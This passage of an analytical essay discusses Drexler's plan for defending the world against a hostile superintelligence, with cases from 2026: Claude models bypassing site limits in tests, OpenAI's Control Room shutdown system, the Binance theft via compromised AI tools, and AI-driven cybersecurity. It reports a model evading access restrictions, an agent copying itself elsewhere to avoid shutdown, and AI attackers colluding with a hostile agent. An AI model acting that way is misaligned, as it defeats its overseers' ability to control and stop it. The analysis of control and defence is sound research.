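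These cases show that a model may be able to do things it doesn't have permission to do, and that restricting one tool does little if the model can find another route. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Removing access is a much firmer limit than telling a model not to use it. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world effects. They involved ordinary Claude models in tests and everyday work, not a superintelligent agent.

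In October, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that they deceived employees with fake job interviews, compromised the company's internal AI tools and stole credentials. They then used an internal service for signing transactions to start moving the money. The service had the authority to approve transfers, and the attackers got it to approve theirs, much as Hardy's customer had used the compiler.

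Binance also lost time because its staff had to work out how to revoke access during the attack. More than 90 per cent of the loss came after the first transfers, of almost $400 million, had alerted the company. A way to revoke access is much more useful if people have built and practised it beforehand. A security expert interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* stressed that the company's own AI tools had become part of the attack. But people planned and directed it. American agencies blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied the accusation.

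OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research workloads and revokes a model's authority quickly, halting its output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. In the earlier OpenAI incident, stopping a run took two and a half hours after a person had begun to review it. The new system shortens only the time after the decision, so people still have to notice the problem and decide to stop the model. If Control Room itself fails, model output stops, which is a sensible default for research. Hospitals couldn't adopt that default everywhere, because some patients would die if the services stopped.

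OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists such measures with sandboxes for research models and close monitoring of models that staff use. OpenAI built Control Room for its current models, so halting one of them quickly is not evidence that it could stop a superintelligent agent that was trying to keep running. Control Room also covers only OpenAI's research infrastructure, so if an agent had copied itself to another company's computers, OpenAI would have to persuade that company to switch it off.

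## Defences prepared before a superintelligence exists

OpenAI can halt its own models, but a superintelligent agent might run on computers that no friendly company controls. In his strongest answer to the objection, Drexler accepts that somebody may build a hostile agent and fail to contain it. He therefore wants people to use superintelligent-level services beforehand to make the world too hard to take over. He thinks people could then live alongside agents that don't share their values. Some of those agents might deserve to count as persons, and a secure society wouldn't have to cripple or enslave them.

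### The four steps

The plan begins with design contests. Some AI services look for ways to disable or seize the hypothetical country while others design defences, and the contest continues until the defences hold by a wide margin. For example, the attackers might find that swarms of cheap drones could destroy the transformers that feed the power grid, and the defenders might propose interceptors and a stock of spare transformers. Drexler would give the simulated attackers better technology than anyone expects real attackers to have, such as drones that dodge most interceptors, and give the defenders far greater numbers. The results would show roughly how many interceptors the country needs.

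In the second step, the country builds and deploys these defences before any hostile agent exists. Bostrom calls the general idea differential technology development, which means developing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones.

The third step is to monitor physical capabilities to get a reliable upper limit on what each untrusted actor could do, whatever it intends. If a company has bought 40,000 motors and a drone needs four, the company can have at most 10,000 drones. A country that wants ten interceptors for every possible drone would need 100,000 interceptors.

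The fourth step is to limit what untrusted actors can obtain. If the company's purchases outgrow the country's defences, officials could inspect its factory, cap its orders or buy more interceptors. Drexler expects crude defences to require harsher limits on what people may own than well-designed ones would.

### Why the defenders might have the advantage

Drexler argues that people can move first against a hostile superintelligence, because it can't interfere with preparations they finish before it exists. In the usual takeover story, the agent moves first against people who have no comparable AI. A civilisation that fears for its survival can also spend enormous sums on these preparations. Drexler writes that people could give their security systems "arbitrarily large advantages in resources" for gathering intelligence, planning and acting.

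He doesn't assume that defensive technology is better than offensive technology. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024), he says that people could simply deploy far more of it. A simple model shows how much more they would need. Let A be the attacker's resources, n the number of targets it can choose between, and k the amount of defence needed to block each unit of attack. If the defences can't move between targets, the defenders' resources D must satisfy

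D > k × n × A

Suppose the defenders have 100 times the attacker's resources and need two units of defence for each unit of attack. They can protect 50 targets, which is too few for a whole country. They could protect more by using defences that move quickly or by reducing the attacker's resources, which is the purpose of the fourth step. Halving those resources would double the number of protected targets.

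The model doesn't fit attacks that spread by themselves. A few vials of an engineered virus could harm millions of people, so a hundredfold advantage in money or factories might not help much once the virus is released. In *Coercive Cooperation* (2025), Drexler grants that stopping an engineered pandemic might be impossible, but argues that advanced AI could monitor gene synthesis everywhere and prevent anyone from making the virus.

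In an exchange with Drexler, Yudkowsky asked how weaker AI systems could "flip the tables" before somebody built stronger ones. Drexler replied that his plan meant "reinforcing the table and bolting it to the floor". Stronger systems could then make any plan, but with limited effect. People could build these defences gradually, without trusting any one system to perform a single drastic act. But they would have to maintain the defences for as long as anyone could build a hostile agent.

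The contests are a weak point because they protect only against attacks that somebody has thought of. Drexler says that thorough contests would need a good approximation to "technological completion", at least in design, which means the contestants would need designs for nearly everything that technology could ever do. A hostile agent would need only one attack they had missed. The AI systems playing the attackers would also have to reveal their best plans, which they might not do if they colluded with the agent. Somebody could also steal the contest records, which would contain excellent attacks.

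### Whether the services arrive in time

Defenders can prepare in advance only if useful services are built before the hostile agent. One participant in the exchange agreed that bounded systems could be good enough at engineering and strategy to prepare strong defences, but expected less careful researchers to build a general agent first unless the careful ones had, at a guess, at least 100 times as many resources. The success of general models since 2019 makes this worry harder to dismiss.

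The services must also come early enough for people to use them. The defences will be ready only if

time to decide + time to build < time between services and agent

If narrow AI services arrive three years before a superintelligent agent, but governments take two years to agree on defences and factories take another two to deliver them, the defences will be ready a year after the agent arrives.

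Drexler's own forecast makes this problem worse. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025) predicts the order in which advanced AI will provide important capabilities. Provably secure software comes first, followed by trustworthy monitoring systems, much greater manufacturing capacity, and the rapid deployment of new designs. Overwhelming physical defences come last because they depend on all the others. Drexler thinks swift progress could shorten the sequence but wouldn't change the order. A hostile agent could cause serious trouble much earlier, with software alone. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic was also in software research, which could speed up long before factory construction does.

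In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler proposes preparing plans now and carrying them out later, which he calls a "late pivot". Governments continue to compete for now, while analysts work out in detail how to switch to defence and experts from rival countries meet unofficially to compare ideas. When the risks become alarming enough, leaders adopt a plan that already exists. Drexler thinks countries could then transform their armed forces in years rather than decades, and perhaps in months.

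Good plans would shorten the time to decide, and might shorten construction a little if they identified the right factories. But leaders would still have to recognise the danger in time, which would be hard if a company took the last few steps towards a superintelligent agent in secret.

### Whether one state pulls ahead

A hostile agent can't oppose preparations made before it exists, but rival states can. A shield that stops every missile also lets its owner attack without fear of retaliation, so a neighbour may see the shield as a threat and build more missiles. Drexler recognised this "security dilemma" in 2019 as a leading strategic problem, but his sketch of an AI-stable world deliberately set aside how states would get there.

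A critic of Drexler's London talk compared the world he describes to water heated past its boiling point without forming a bubble, where the bubble stands for an attempt at world domination. Everyone in that world has superintelligent-level services, and each state holds back because the others are strong enough to stop it. But if the United States discovered a much more efficient kind of AI chip and kept it secret, only the United States would have the hardware to run its AI software, even if the software leaked to other countries. The other states would then no longer be strong enough to stop it, and it could attempt world domination.

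The critic added that equal capabilities might not be enough either. Every state's advisers could correctly report that whoever attacks first will win. Or a second state might have to take temporary control of the world to stop the attacker, for example to hunt down weapons that the attacker had spread. Deterrence is also difficult if states can't agree on what counts as aggression.

Drexler's later reply, *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, argues that no state can be confident of winning, because nobody knows which methods will succeed, what rivals have developed in secret, or how new weapons will perform in a real war. A state also can't be sure of its lead if it doesn't know what its rivals have already stolen. Drexler gives the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years when investigators discovered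 it in 2023.

He concedes that the gap between two states could eventually grow so large that one could dominate the other. Uncertainty about who is ahead helps to keep the peace, because if one state became the obvious leader, the other might strike first. For example, it could explode a nuclear weapon high above the ocean, and the electromagnetic pulse would destroy data centres hundreds of kilometres away without directly killing anyone.

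*Coercive Cooperation* puts the choice between cooperation and domination into numbers. The table shows the result for one of two states.

| | Rival cooperates | Rival seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| State cooperates | 95 | −100 |
| State seeks domination | 100 | 100 or −100 |

Drexler says that informed, rational states with confidence in each other would cooperate. But on these numbers, confidence isn't enough. If a state knows that its rival will cooperate, it gets 100 by seeking domination and only 95 by cooperating. If it knows that its rival will seek domination, it should do the same, because a gamble is better than certain defeat. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better by seeking domination whatever its rival does, even though both would prefer mutual cooperation to a fight for domination.

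Verification could solve this problem, even with poor inspectors. Suppose inspectors detect cheating with probability d, and detection leads to an arms race that each side is equally likely to win, so the race is worth 0 on average. Cheating is then worth 100 × (1 − d) on average, which is less than the 95 from complying if d is above 5 per cent.

Uncertainty helps too. If a state expects to win a race with probability p, the race is worth

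100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100

This exceeds 95 only if p is above 97.5 per cent. Hardly any government could honestly claim to be so sure.

These results depend heavily on the small difference between 95 and 100. If cooperation were worth only 20, inspectors would have to catch 80 per cent of cheats, and a state would prefer the race with a 60 per cent chance of winning. Drexler defends the small difference by pointing to the wealth that advanced AI could create. Suppose every tenfold increase in wealth is equally valuable. If the world economy grows a thousandfold, a state that keeps half of it gains three such increases. Taking 90 per cent instead of half adds only about a quarter of another. But he admits that his numbers may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary", and some leaders care more about a disputed province than about wealth.

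He also names three obstacles to cooperation. Leaders may not know that strong defences are possible, military institutions are organised around winning, and each side fears that the other will exploit any concession. He suggests that a state which understands the benefits of cooperation could put pressure on one that doesn't, mostly by warning it of dangers they both face, since threats would be less credible and more provocative. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he writes that the pressures favour cooperation, "but not automatically". He leaves open what happens if one state pulls far ahead before states agree to cooperate.

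### How much surveillance, and who controls it

The amount of surveillance needed depends mainly on the size of the smallest thing that could do enormous damage. If an attack needs a large factory, satellites and occasional inspections might be enough. If it needs only a machine that fits on a laboratory bench, somebody has to monitor every laboratory. Drexler doesn't say how small such things might become.

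He does propose ways to make surveillance less intrusive. *Security without Dystopia* (2024) describes AI systems that examine detailed records inside a secure computer and report only specific signs of a threat. Human investigators can ask a limited number of questions, and only about particular cases. They see anonymous data unless strong evidence unlocks more, much as a court order would. Several institutions may have to approve the most sensitive searches. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent for such limits between hostile states when they allowed each other to inspect missile sites under agreed restrictions.

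Query limits would prevent investigators from spying on everybody, but they don't solve the problem of rare threats. Suppose DNA manufacturers receive a million orders a year, and ten come from people trying to build a pandemic virus. Suppose also that a monitor catches 99 per cent of dangerous orders and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. Investigators would have to check about 1,000 harmless orders a year, which seems tolerable. But the chance that at least one dangerous order gets through is almost 10 per cent a year, or 63 per cent over ten years. To do much better, the country would need further checks on what happens inside laboratories.

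Drexler acknowledges that large monitoring systems would be complex, could fail in many ways and would have to earn the trust of people who distrust one another. In *Coercive Cooperation*, he also admits that AI with so much power to intervene "immediately suggests dystopian prospects". He replies that such prospects have many other sources, and that any realistic way of governing power will need advanced AI. This is probably true, but it doesn't explain how to keep the AI's power to intervene in check.

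The security services could also become the means of takeover, and an ambitious general could be as dangerous here as a superintelligent agent. If the services have 100 times the resources of any attacker, whoever captures them gets the same advantage, along with detailed records on everybody, weapons already in position and legal authority to use them.

Drexler wants weapons with precise limits that other states can verify, which would reduce the damage from misuse. An interceptor that can't leave its own country's airspace is of little use for conquest, though it could still help a government control its own people. Dividing authority over the defences would also help, but it makes them easier to block. Suppose the defences can act only if three of five institutions agree, and an agent has an independent 10 per cent chance of capturing each institution. The agent needs three institutions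 either to misuse the defences or to block them, and it has a 0.9 per cent chance of capturing that many. If four institutions must agree, the chance of misuse falls to 0.05 per cent, but the chance of blocking rises to 8 per cent because the agent needs to capture only two.

The critic of Drexler's talk thought comprehensive AI services (CAIS) would lead to rule by a small group. Giving everyone full access would let anyone try to destroy the world, but if only a few people had access, nobody could remove them from power. The critic also thought that protective systems covering the whole world would eventually have to make their own decisions, which would bring back the general agents that CAIS was supposed to avoid.

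Drexler partly answers the last point, since a security service can follow policies that people have chosen instead of pursuing a goal of its own. But the plan doesn't yet settle who would choose those policies and command the most powerful services in the world. Drexler says that impartial security services raise questions about law, enforcement and constitutions that he can't explore in his analysis. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* also says that he writes little about how a world with such capabilities could go badly wrong.

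### Cybersecurity in 2026 as a partial test

Drexler expects secure software to be the first part of the defences to become possible, and in 2026 defenders made a serious attempt to use AI before attackers could. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general model that was unusually good at hacking. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected companies access so that they could secure their software, but it didn't release the model to the public. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this a "differential access program". The program resembles a small version of Drexler's first two steps.

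*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. But attackers need to exploit a flaw as well as find it, and the evidence on finding flaws differs from the evidence on exploiting them.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, mostly of the ability to exploit flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The difference suggests that Glasswing's members were roughly four months ahead of people using the best rival model. Only one of the tests dealt with defence, so the lead is a better measure of what attackers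 would gain than of what defenders gained.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Twenty-one organisations recorded 142 per cent more serious flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262 per cent more in May. Epoch AI notes that the increase could be due to spending, since Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if companies had paid for as much searching. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that leading models did a year's worth of its testing in under three weeks. But Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program that people and AI tools had already checked very thoroughly. This is quite encouraging for defenders because it suggests that intensive checking can leave little for the next model to find.

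Good defences may also have held up against Claude Mythos Preview itself. The British AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model did significantly better than earlier models on simulated attacks with many steps. It completed the whole attack in the Cooling Tower simulation in three of ten attempts, and no other model completed it. However, Quinn, a journalist who covered the evaluation, reported that the institute couldn't tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

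The restriction on Mythos Preview gave companies more time, but they still had to fix the flaws they found. Epoch AI concluded that if such models became widely available, people would need to repair flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

A case in October showed how difficult it can be to prepare defences in advance. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers noticed several bugs in 2024 in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites. Nobody could exploit the bugs, so they stayed unfixed. In 2026 another team used AI to turn them into working attacks and warned the foundation that maintains PHP. The same bugs had become dangerous because attackers had better tools. A defence that is adequate against today's attackers may therefore need to be rebuilt before the next generation of models arrives.

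The foundation released emergency fixes on 21 October. OpenAI said that AI had found the problem before attackers did, according to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026). But word of the flaws leaked early, and *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies saw attempts to exploit them before the fixes came out. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites.

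Website owners around the world hurried to install the fixes, and Whittaker judged that they had largely averted a wave of mass hacking. It is hard to know how much the fixes helped. Irei asks whether the industry overreacted, and few attacks might have succeeded even without them. Five days after the emergency release, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described another related flaw, which had no emergency fix.

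Restricting one model also leaves attackers free to use others. Epoch AI cites a claim by the start-up AISLE that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. Attackers could run such models without any company's permission.

Finding flaws first helps only if the repairs reach everyone who needs them. A model available only to a few large companies does little for a small firm that hasn't installed last year's updates. Drexler's plan has the same requirement, since its advantage comes from deploying defences on a very large scale.

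### From software to physical defence

Software attackers can copy a program at almost no cost and send it across a border unseen, whereas a drone factory needs motors, electricity and a building, all of which inspectors can count. Drexler's third and fourth steps depend on this difference, and the events of 2026 hardly tested them. Glasswing kept one model away from attackers for a time, but nobody could set an upper limit on what attackers could do with the others.

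In other respects, software is much easier to defend. A developer can write one fix and send it to millions of computers within hours, while a country has to manufacture every interceptor and put it in the right place. Defenders can read their own code, attack a copy of it as often as they like, and sometimes prove that a whole class of attacks is impossible. They can't test a physical defence as thoroughly, because a simulated biological virus may behave differently from a real one. The people defending websites also faced human attackers using AI models much weaker than a superintelligent agent.

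The owner of a hacked website can often restore it from a backup and install the fix afterwards. Nobody can undo a pandemic, so the defences against an engineered virus would have to work the first time somebody tried to make one.
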